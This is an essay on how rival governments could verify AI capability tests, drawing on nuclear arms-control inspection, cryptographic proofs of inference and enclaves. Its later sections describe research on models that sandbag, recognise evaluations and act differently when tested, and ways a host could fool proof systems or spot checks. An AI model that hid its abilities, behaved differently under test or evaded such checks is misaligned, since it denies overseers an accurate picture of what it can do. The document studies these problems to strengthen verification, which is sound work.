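Proving only part of the calculation saves time. Lim and Yong divide a 70-billion-parameter model's work into 163 pieces. The host commits to the values passed between them, then proves the first and last pieces and three others chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds. But if just one of the middle pieces is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. A host that had to falsify ten answers to get below the limit, each through one false piece, would be caught about 17% of the time. The random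 choice must also come from outside the host, which could otherwise keep trying new versions until the selection missed the false piece. In a test on GPT-2, each try took 12.5 milliseconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a random path through the model, from its output back to its input. Generating a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the weights and values along the path. It is mainly meant to detect the use of a substantially different model.

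FlashProve-Next, which Song, an independent researcher, published in November 2026, combines spot checks with secrecy and avoids the integer version. The company runs its ordinary floating-point model and records the intermediate values, then commits to them and proves a random sample of steps. For each sampled step, the proof recalculates the output from the values the chip actually used, allowing for a small rounding error. Errors can't build up across steps because each check starts afresh. An honest company should therefore always be able to produce a proof, so refusals no longer leak anything.

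Song tested the allowance for rounding on five models and found no false rejections in about 1.85 million blocks of calculation. This is good evidence that false rejections are rare, but a true rate of 1.6 per million blocks could also have produced this result. With 315 checks per reply, that rate would mean one failed proof in about 2,000 replies. Song's target of about one in a million depends on the assumption that the chips' rounding always stays within stated bounds, which needs new tests for each type of hardware.

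FlashProve-Next also conceals more than FlashProve does, including the company's hidden instructions and the model's private reasoning. FlashProve reveals the model's general design, such as the number of layers, which a government might consider secret. FlashProve-Next is meant to conceal this too, although its current version still fixes some of the dimensions publicly. Both systems reveal the customer's request and the visible reply.

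FlashProve-Next's tolerance for errors is the main problem for a weapons test. By default, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation or just under half of the generated tokens break the rules. This is reasonable for catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly all the computation would then be wrong. But a host that wants a low score can cheat by changing far less. If its model writes 200 tokens of reasoning followed by an answer letter, changing the letter alters only 0.5% of the reply. The host could run the right model and change as many answer letters as it needed, and its proofs would still be valid. Song lists small output changes among the things the system does not protect against.

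Reducing the tolerance to 10% would take 2,073 random checks instead of 315, about 6.6 times the work, and the checks would still miss a single changed letter. The parties could require one-letter answers without reasoning, so that changing the letter changes the whole reply, but many models do better when they can reason first. The proof could instead always include the step that produces the final answer, though the host might then alter the reasoning that leads to it.

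FlashProve-Next has also handled only small models so far. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song ran a 4-billion-parameter model using only six random checks, far too few for real security. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the system proved only selected calculations, with the weights public. Including all the supporting work, a proof for the smallest model took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore suggests that companies prove a random 1% of their replies, but two governments checking a single test would need proofs of every reply.

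## Checking that the model, the test and the effort were genuine

Even if an enclave or a cryptographic proof works perfectly, the inspector still has to ask whether the tested model is the one in use, whether the test questions were good, and whether the testers tried hard enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the problems of identifying the model and protecting both sides' secrets nearly solved in theory, at least for basic tests. They are much less hopeful about making the test effective, and say that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that the testers drew out everything a model can do.

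### Is it the model in use?

Nuclear inspectors establish an object's identity by tracking it. The New START inspection annex (hosted by NTI) required each side to put a unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber, never change it, and give the other side the data. For warheads, inspectors would rely on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of seals, escorts and locked rooms, which took a lot of work in the British–Norwegian exercises.

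A hash of a model's weights is a better identifier than a missile's serial number, because it is computed from the weights themselves, while anyone can paint the same number on another missile. But a missile can only be in one place, whereas a host can run the tested model in one building and a stronger one next door, so someone has to check the hash wherever the host runs a model.

The Cambridge enclave prototype made this check when it loaded a model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working service that also checks the model's settings. *KNOX* (2026) extends the check to individual answers with a signed record that ties each output to its input and to the hash of the weights, so nobody can quietly substitute another model.

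The weights are only part of what a user gets, and a search tool or a filter can make the same model more or less helpful to a weapon maker. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), which is mainly about companies that secretly steer their chatbots' answers, proposes a single attestation covering the weights, the filters, the sampling settings, the surrounding code and the time. A tamper-evident log would record later changes. Two governments would need to add the model's tools to that list, since a model tested without web search and deployed with it would pass any check on the weights alone. Even then, a hash can only confirm that the search program is the same, and the web pages it searches could still change.

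Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Comparing hashes then shows that the files differ, but not by how much. They suggest a cryptographic record of every change, which might let a developer show that the new model is a slightly altered version of the old one. But a little extra training can remove a model's refusals, so a model should be retested whenever its hash changes.

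Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

Inspectors can do some checks without special hardware. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that reruns a random sample of a model's outputs and checks them against the claimed weights. The checker needs the weights, so the method works for published models but not for a rival's secret one. If the model is available to the public, inspectors could also repeat the test through the ordinary service. A very different score would expose a swap, though a similar score could come from a different model that is equally good at those questions.

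None of these checks would reveal a stronger model that the host never declared. Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence agencies to notice some powerful systems from their economic or military effects, but think models used for AI research or hacking could be hard to detect. A confirmed finding should therefore apply only to a named model and configuration, not to everything a country has.

### Are the questions any good?

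A warhead inspector can test a detector with a sealed source whose contents are public, as the makers of the AVNG did. In a self-test of an AI model, the questions are part of the measuring instrument, and the inspector may not be allowed to read them. A host could put wrong answers in the key or leave out information that anyone would need to answer a question. Either would lower the score without changing the model.

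The obvious remedy is a spot check. The host commits separately to each of 400 questions and its answer, the inspector picks 20 at random, and the host opens those for experts to judge. If *s* of the 400 are shams and the inspector opens *n*, the chance of finding none is

C(400 − *s*, *n*) / C(400, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Sham questions | Chance that 20 openings miss them all | Chance that 40 openings miss them all |
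|---|---|---|
| 20 (5%) | 35% | 12% |
| 40 (10%) | 12% | 1% |
| 80 (20%) | 1% | Under 0.01% |

The further a model's true score is above the limit, the more shams the host needs. Suppose the limit is 40 points and the model answers 45% of genuine questions correctly but no sham ones. The host needs 45 shams to get just below the limit, and 20 openings would miss them all about 9% of the time. If the model answers 60% correctly, the host needs 134 shams, and 20 openings would miss them all only about once in 4,500 attempts. The spot check would therefore catch a large fraud almost every time, but it is less reliable when the true score is close to the limit.

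Opening a question exposes it to the inspector's experts, who may learn something about weapons from it, and the host can't use it again in a secret test. Opening 40 questions instead of 20 doubles that loss. Letting the host choose which questions to open would avoid exposing the most sensitive material, but it would also let the host hide sham questions.

An AI reviewer might check the whole set of questions while revealing less. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) run a language model inside an enclave so that it can answer questions about a secret document without disclosing the sensitive parts. They train the model to resist repeating secrets, and a separate monitor rewrites any output that reveals too much. Two governments could have a public model read all 400 questions in this way and report only how many are clear, relevant and correctly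 keyed.

The host could test bad questions on its own copy of that reviewer until it found some that passed. Human experts should therefore still judge a few opened questions, and the inspector could compare their verdicts with the reviewer's. Like other enclaves, this one requires both sides to trust the chipmaker.

Even excellent test questions are useless if the host prepared the model for them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score under 30% on new data of the same kind, if its developer knew the audit data beforehand. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, because the developer really is using the committed model. Six of the nine published auditing schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

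Their solution is to make the developer commit to the model first and then test it on fresh data. A host that wants a low score would cheat in the opposite direction, by training its model to fail the questions it expects. In a self-test, the host writes the questions, so committing to the model first doesn't help, and a spot check of the questions would find nothing wrong. This is the strongest reason to have the inspector or a third party supply the test, even though that means protecting more secrets.

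### Did the testers try hard enough?

A host that wanted to hide plutonium would surround it with lead. Weak elicitation similarly hides a model's capabilities in a test, even if nobody intends it to. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks for AI agents, elicitation affected the results much more than the model version did.

More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit many answers to each task. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields,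 increasing it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Two software tests and a medical one gained less than 1.5 points each. The gains also varied a lot between models.

None of these was a weapons test, but the figures show that a host could sometimes move a model's score from just above a limit to well below it by giving the model less time to work. The problem may be growing, because the newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets. A small budget that was adequate for testing last year's model may therefore understate what a newer one can do.

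The inspector should therefore ask for a curve of scores at different budgets and check whether it has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the end of the curve as

*g* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y*₂ is the score at the full budget and *y*₁ the score at half of it. They call the remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 36 with 5 million tokens and 38 with 10 million. Then *g* is about 6.6, and at that rate a tenfold larger budget would take the score to nearly 45. With a limit of 40, the inspector shouldn't accept the 38. A flat curve would be more reassuring, but it could also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools.

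Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% from the information released with them. Vague wording and incomplete descriptions of the test were among the main reasons. Since current reporting practices offer little help, an agreement between governments would have to specify the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts before anyone ran the test.

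The results of trials with people also depend on how well the participants use AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. A host could exploit this by recruiting volunteers who use AI badly. The two sides could set a minimum standard of training for participants, or add a group of experienced AI users.

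### Models that underperform

Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with than a small budget. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of them trained to hide some of their ability, and a second team try to find those two. The second team first questioned the models and examined their internal activity. After 160 hours, it had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others. In a second round, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

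The same experiment had much more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the task brought both weakened models back to full performance. Some of the honest models also improved, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging.

An inspector may not care much whether brief training restored a hidden skill or added a new one. If the agreement limits what a model can do after such training, the score counts either way. That limit makes sense for a rival worried about stolen weights, since a thief could train them too. But a host whose customers cannot train the model could fairly complain that the test exaggerates the danger of its product.

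The spot check could supply the training examples. The host has already disclosed the 20 opened questions and answers, so the two sides could train a copy of the model on them inside the enclave and then test it on the other 380. The team in the contest had at most 16 examples. The approach still needs testing on other kinds of model, because both sandbagging models came from one Llama model with artificially locked skills. Taylor and colleagues caution that such skills may be easier to unlock than those of a model that underperforms without being made to.

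A model can behave differently in a test only if it can tell that it is in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a test record as more likely to be a test than a record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The models were asked directly, so these scores don't show how often a model recognises a test without prompting.

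Inspectors cannot rely on a model to say when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An inspector who looked only at those remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

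A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more safely, but it does not always do so. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that give instructions to robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, against 39% otherwise. In one episode, a model concluded that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, but carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. This evidence is about safe behaviour and does not show that models hide weapons knowledge. Still, a set of 400 exam questions is easy to recognise as a test, so the inspector should assume that the model can do so.

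### Proving that something is absent

The nuclear methods described so far mostly confirm that something is present. In dismantlement, the host wants credit for destroying a warhead, so a dishonest host would present a fake. A host that claims low uplift instead benefits if the test finds nothing. The closer precedents are inspections in which the host says an object is not the weapon the treaty limits.

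The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from the canister to distinguish the SS-25's one nuclear warhead from the SS-20's three, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. This was the treaty's only verification rule that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts, according to Sandia's *Radiation detection in treaty verification*.

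New START inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects the host called non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports their use in Russia. Neutron detectors can detect plutonium but would miss a weapon that contained only uranium, which emits few neutrons.

In *The Absent-Minded Inspector*, Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser (2021) propose using gamma rays to check for both materials. Lead blocks gamma rays easily, so their procedure also checks for shielding. The inspector measures a caesium source on its own, then puts the closed container between the source and the detector. The drop in the signal shows how much shielding the container holds. The inspector then removes the source and measures any gamma rays coming from the container.

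The device gives one of three results. It reports an *anomaly* if the container emits more radiation than the background can explain. If it doesn't, the result is *inconclusive* when the shielding is thick enough to hide a weapon's worth of material, and *absence confirmed* when it isn't. In a simulation with half an inch of lead, detecting a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium took a fraction of a second, while detecting 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium took about 17 minutes.

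Researchers have also tried absence checks in the field. In March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) staged an inspection at a former military site in Switzerland, under an imagined agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage near certain bases. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes the procedures. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, discusses the neutron and gamma measurements inspectors used to confirm that selected items were non-nuclear.

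An AI agreement could use the same three results: anomaly, inconclusive and confirmation. A score above the limit would be an anomaly. A low score would be inconclusive if scores were still rising when testing stopped or testers had not tried brief training. It would count as confirmation only after both checks. Without the inconclusive category, a host could have a poor test counted as a pass.

The shielding measurement is harder to copy for AI, because lead weakens the rays from a caesium source and from plutonium alike, whereas a model can show one skill in full and hide another. An inspector could check that the test procedure brings out a harmless skill of known strength, but this would not show that it brings out a dangerous one. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging failed to restore its performance on tasks where it was.

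Absence checks also have an advantage over AI tests because there is little secret information to protect. In Lepowsky and colleagues' proposed scheme, inspectors accept every declared weapon as genuine and measure only the other objects, so they never examine a real weapon. In an AI test, a model with low uplift may still be one of the host's most valuable secrets, and the test questions are sensitive whatever the result.

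### Is a warning easier to confirm?

A few successes are enough to warn that a model can help with weapons, but an assurance that it can't has to cover all the ways of using the model that nobody has tried. If a test offers four possible answers to each question, a model that guesses has about a 1 in 17 million chance of getting 12 chosen questions right. The inspector can therefore be fairly sure that a model that gets all 12 right didn't do so by chance. But if a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3% with the same prompts and tools, and much higher with better ones.

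The state giving the warning must choose its 12 questions before it sees the answers. A model that was only guessing would get about 100 of 400 questions right, and anyone could pick 12 of those afterwards. The state could commit to a short list in advance or let the receiving state choose from the larger set.

A more serious objection is that someone could train a model on the test answers and then present it as dangerous. If the developer has published the weights, the receiving state can rule out tampering by comparing the model's hash with that of the public file. The developer might still have trained the model on the test questions by accident, so the model may be able to repeat those answers but not help with anything else. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions after the model's release.

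The warning state's prompt might also contain most of the answer. To check this, the receiving state could give the same prompt and tools to an older model that both sides consider harmless. If the older model succeeds too, most of the answer probably came from the prompt.

These precautions can establish that a model has a capability, but not that it provides uplift. People might find the same help in a textbook or through an ordinary search, so a warning about uplift still needs a comparison with people who don't have the model. Even so, a warning about a public model is easier to confirm than an assurance about a secret one, because the receiver can repeat the test and improve on it. An assurance can only mean that a named model stayed below the limit when tested on a given date with a stated amount of effort.

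### The missing physical signature

Some specialists doubt that arms-control methods transfer to AI at all. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that satellites and neutron detectors take physical measurements that experts can validate independently against objective standards. They argue that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. Researchers are trying to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with how military AI would behave in a crisis, but their argument also applies to uplift.

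One reply is that computing leaves physical traces even if ability does not. Chips use electricity, occupy buildings and exchange data through cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large data centres are doing: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that record power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Fujimoto and Benz themselves recommend research on monitoring computing power in military AI.

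This answers only part of the objection. Power use can help reveal an undeclared data centre or a large training run, but a model that can explain how to make a weapon uses no more electricity than one that can't. Baker and colleagues likewise say that a confirmed score does not show whether the agreed limit addresses the danger.

Models have one advantage over warheads as objects of inspection, which is that inspectors can copy a model exactly, run it thousands of times and try different prompts without wearing it out. A model's answers are also measurements, and they are as repeatable as a neutron count if the two sides control the rounding and sampling. The SS-25 check was also indirect, since inspectors used neutron counts to infer how many warheads were present, and used that number to infer which missile was in the canister.

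Physics supports the inference from neutrons. Plutonium emits them whether or not an inspector is present, and an inspector can look for the amount of shielding needed to hide them. No known law connects a low test score to a lack of ability in the same way. The sceptics are therefore right about the hardest case, an assurance from a host that may be cheating, but their objection is much weaker against checks on a model's identity or a warning that others can reproduce.

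The best evidence of whether a host made a genuine effort may come from its staff. A host that deliberately weakens a model needs people to do the training, choose poor settings or ignore a suspicious result, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but their effect uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

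## Getting rival governments to accept the procedure

By August 2000, American scientists had a machine that could confirm six facts about a real weapon pit without revealing the measurements behind them. More than 26 years later, no treaty uses such a machine. Anyone planning an equivalent for AI needs to know how far the equipment is to blame, because better engineering cannot overcome a security official's refusal or a president's lack of interest.

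### Why no treaty has used the machines

For most of the Cold War, arms-control treaties created almost no need for warhead detectors. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, the United States and the Soviet Union verified their agreements of the 1970s entirely with satellites and other intelligence. The INF Treaty brought in inspectors, but mainly to watch the destruction of missiles and launchers. START I, which took effect in 1994, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and had a 74-page inspection protocol, but the two sides relied on counting rules, so neither had to prove that an individual warhead was real.

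That explanation is weaker for the late 1990s. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin said in a joint statement at Helsinki in March 1997 that a START III treaty would cover the destruction of warheads and make warhead stocks more transparent. They planned to begin negotiating once START II took effect, but START II ran into trouble over ratification, and the two countries abandoned it in 2002. The Trilateral Initiative also ended that year, and Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed strategic warheads but contained no verification rules of its own. By then Russian officials had watched the Los Alamos machine work, so the two governments were choosing to leave out checks that they had at least begun to learn how to do.

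Security officials slowed the work. British officials thought any useful part of a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum was too sensitive to show, and a host's review of foreign equipment might have taken 18 months. American officials did approve a machine for use on a real pit with Russians in the room, but that was an easy case because the machine was American. Neither the Trilateral Initiative nor the AVNG project reached routine inspections, so security officials never had to make a final decision about foreign equipment.

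The loss of political interest fits the dates best. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much checking they involved. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight, so governments often sign without any means of checking. They did this work at a two-day research event, and the exact figures depend on how they classified each agreement, but a fall from 17 to zero is hard to explain by classification alone.

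Unsolved technical problems probably made it easier for politicians to lose interest. As long as authentication was incomplete, an official who disliked the idea could recommend more research.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, ending its legal limits and the right to inspect. No on-site inspections had taken place since March 2020, when they stopped because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

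Research on warhead verification has continued without a treaty to apply it to. Sandia described a third version of its template system in 2024, and the scheme for cryptographic warhead declarations followed in 2025. People with experience of negotiating and inspecting are harder to replace. Mayhew and colleagues fear that negotiators will lack the necessary skills when governments next want an agreement. Their project brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers, from states with and without nuclear weapons, for a three-day workshop that included a simulated negotiation over how to verify warheads.

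The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the treaty's joint commission failed to resolve the dispute. Governments find it hard to back down once such accusations become public, so two governments testing AI models would need a confidential place to discuss an unexpected result before either announced it.

### When doubt leads to demands for access

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the most serious case against relying on better technology. It begins with the early 1963 negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

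Experts could not decide for governments how many inspections were enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose instruments pick up 100 suspicious tremors a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors visit sites at random. With three visits, they would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and with seven, a 53% chance. A statistician can calculate these chances but cannot tell a government whether either is good enough. Governments would face the same kind of decision about whether to accept a 12% chance of missing 40 sham questions in an AI test.

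Daley argues that this political choice interacts badly with secrecy. A host that fears espionage limits what the inspector can see, which leaves the inspector with doubts. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to those doubts and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the host's fear of espionage, and the cycle repeats.

Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because the analysis that helps an inspector catch cheating can also extract more secrets from the same data. A series of routine reports from a laboratory's chips might reveal how often it runs experiments. The host also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored records using the AI systems available in ten years.

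Critics may also exploit a technically sound doubt. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of the ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught.

Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which would require continuous monitoring of data centres. A yes-or-no uplift finding seems safer because it gives a rival very little to analyse, but it could prompt requests for more evidence. If a legislator in the inspector's country asks whether the testers gave the model enough time, the natural response is to request its scores at several token budgets, which would reveal the exact score the host wanted to hide. Others might want 40 opened questions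 instead of 20, or the training records to rule out sandbagging. Each request is reasonable, but together they would expose most of the file. Since nobody can prove that testers have drawn out everything a model can do, a determined critic could always ask for more.

The parties can avoid some of this by turning follow-up requests into further yes-or-no questions. For example, an enclave could report only whether the scores had levelled off, without releasing them. The agreement would list the permitted follow-ups and limit their number. This is close to what Daley calls *filterability*, the requirement that the equipment separate the agreed answer from everything else and let the host check what left the room.

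Daley also proposes that a panel both sides trust should try to defeat the procedure before anyone relies on it. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. A critic who later raised an objection the panel had already tested would have to explain why that test was inadequate. Daley expects such measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

This cycle of doubts can stop. When American negotiators worried that a canister might hide a banned SS-20, a single neutron measurement satisfied them. Their worry was specific and both governments wanted the treaty, so the case still supports Daley's point about politics. It also illustrates his caveat that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival any warning.

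### Technical work before an agreement

The test-ban dispute is also the best evidence that scientists from rival countries can make progress before their governments agree. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group organised three international trials of exchanging and analysing seismic data, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and Daley notes that its verification system included concepts the group had spent two decades developing and testing. The treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is operating and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

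The seismologists could practise on earthquakes, which happen in many countries and are not secret. AI engineers can similarly practise on a model with published weights, which both sides can measure as often as they like. But the engineers have far less time. If a procedure took 20 years to develop, the models it was designed for would be long out of use by the time it was ready. Daley suggests short rounds of work that governments can revise as they go, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

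The British-Norwegian exercises made such cooperation seem normal, but they are weaker evidence because the two countries were allies and no treaty followed. The Trilateral experts came from rival states, but their nearly 200 meetings led to no treaty either.

Joint technical work has not been enough to produce an agreement, but it can determine whether governments are able to use an opportunity for one. The seismologists had already run two international trials when treaty negotiations began in 1994. The Trilateral Initiative lasted only six years, and the Sarov laboratory did not demonstrate its prototype until seven years after the initiative ended.

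### Washington and Beijing in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. The two countries had not held direct talks on AI safety for two years, as the newsletter aisafetychina noted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The article also quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said the two sides would not need to trust each other first, only to recognise that both were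 vulnerable. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to the dialogue and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one. The two are nearly identical, but the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither mentions exchanging or confirming test results.

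Bessent came closer to the subject on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would mean sharing methods, which is much less than sharing results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list even this topic, and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date for that month's exchange.

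Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for U.S.-China coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on test results, and reports that the two presidents will meet again in Miami in mid-December.

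The incident channel could carry a warning about a dangerous public model, but it isn't clear that it would. A test can show that a model gives strong uplift before anyone has misused it, and officials might not call that an incident. Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have also failed in crises. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Even if a warning arrives, the receiving government still needs some way to check the claim.

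### A first joint exercise

Current policy allows for a small technical exercise. Bessent wants to discuss testing methods, and Quartz (2026) reported in July that China was seeking technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

The engineers could begin without meeting. Each government would download the same published model, check its hash, and run the same 200 public questions. Each would publish a cryptographic commitment to its score, and both would reveal their scores on the same day. If the scores differed, the engineers would look for the cause in the rounding, the prompts or the marking. This fits the "parallel" approach that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes from Matt Sheehan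 of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither side makes its testing depend on a concession from the other.

The joint exercise could take place in a third country, with one government acting as host and the other as inspector. The questions might be about brewing, which involves keeping a microorganism alive but has nothing to do with weapons.

1. The two sides choose a published model and agree on one question: does it answer fewer than 120 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly?
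2. The host commits to the model. The inspector writes 200 new questions and commits to them and their answers, and both sides treat them as secret.
3. Engineers from both governments review the whole test program and compile it separately to check that they get the same file.
4. They buy several identical computers locally. The inspector picks one at random for the test, and each side takes another away to examine.
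5. With both sides watching and the network disconnected, the host loads the model and the inspector loads the questions. The computer displays only yes or no.
6. Afterwards they open everything, including the computer's memory, to see whether the answer was right and whether any secrets remained.

The last step, which a warhead inspector can never take, is the main reason to use harmless material.

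The exercise should include a second, stronger model to show that the computer can also display "no". A model that usually gets half of such questions right would reach 120 correct answers less than 1% of the time, and one that usually gets 70% right would fall short of 120 just as rarely. The engineers should therefore choose two models with about that difference in accuracy.

The two sides should also practise cheating, which the hosts in the first British–Norwegian exercise did not do. Before each of ten further rounds, the host would secretly toss a coin and commit to the result. On heads it would cheat, for example by tampering with the computer or hiding an instruction to answer badly in a settings file. After each round, the inspector would say whether it thought the host had cheated. An inspector who only guessed would have about a 1% chance of being right in at least nine of the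 ten rounds.

Some practical obstacles would remain. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the engineers should choose a model small enough to run on older ones. Each government would also have to decide who speaks for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies involved in AI policy, none of which is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and describes a similar problem in China. The exercise would not need the developer's permission, though, because it has already published the model.

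The exercise would show how long two rival governments take to approve a test program and what they argue about. Preparation and approval took up most of the 2024 enclave pilot even among friendly organisations, and these governments would surely need weeks. They would also discover any disagreement over words such as "malfunction", like the one between Britain and Norway over "the facility". The cheating rounds would give a first measure of how often an inspector notices a simple trick.

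A clean result would be weak evidence that the computer could withstand serious espionage, because neither government would reveal its best method of attack in a practice run. An official who approved a set of brewing questions might not approve one about pathogens. The engineers would not learn whether a model had a hidden dangerous skill, or whether their governments would accept an unwelcome answer about their own best models.
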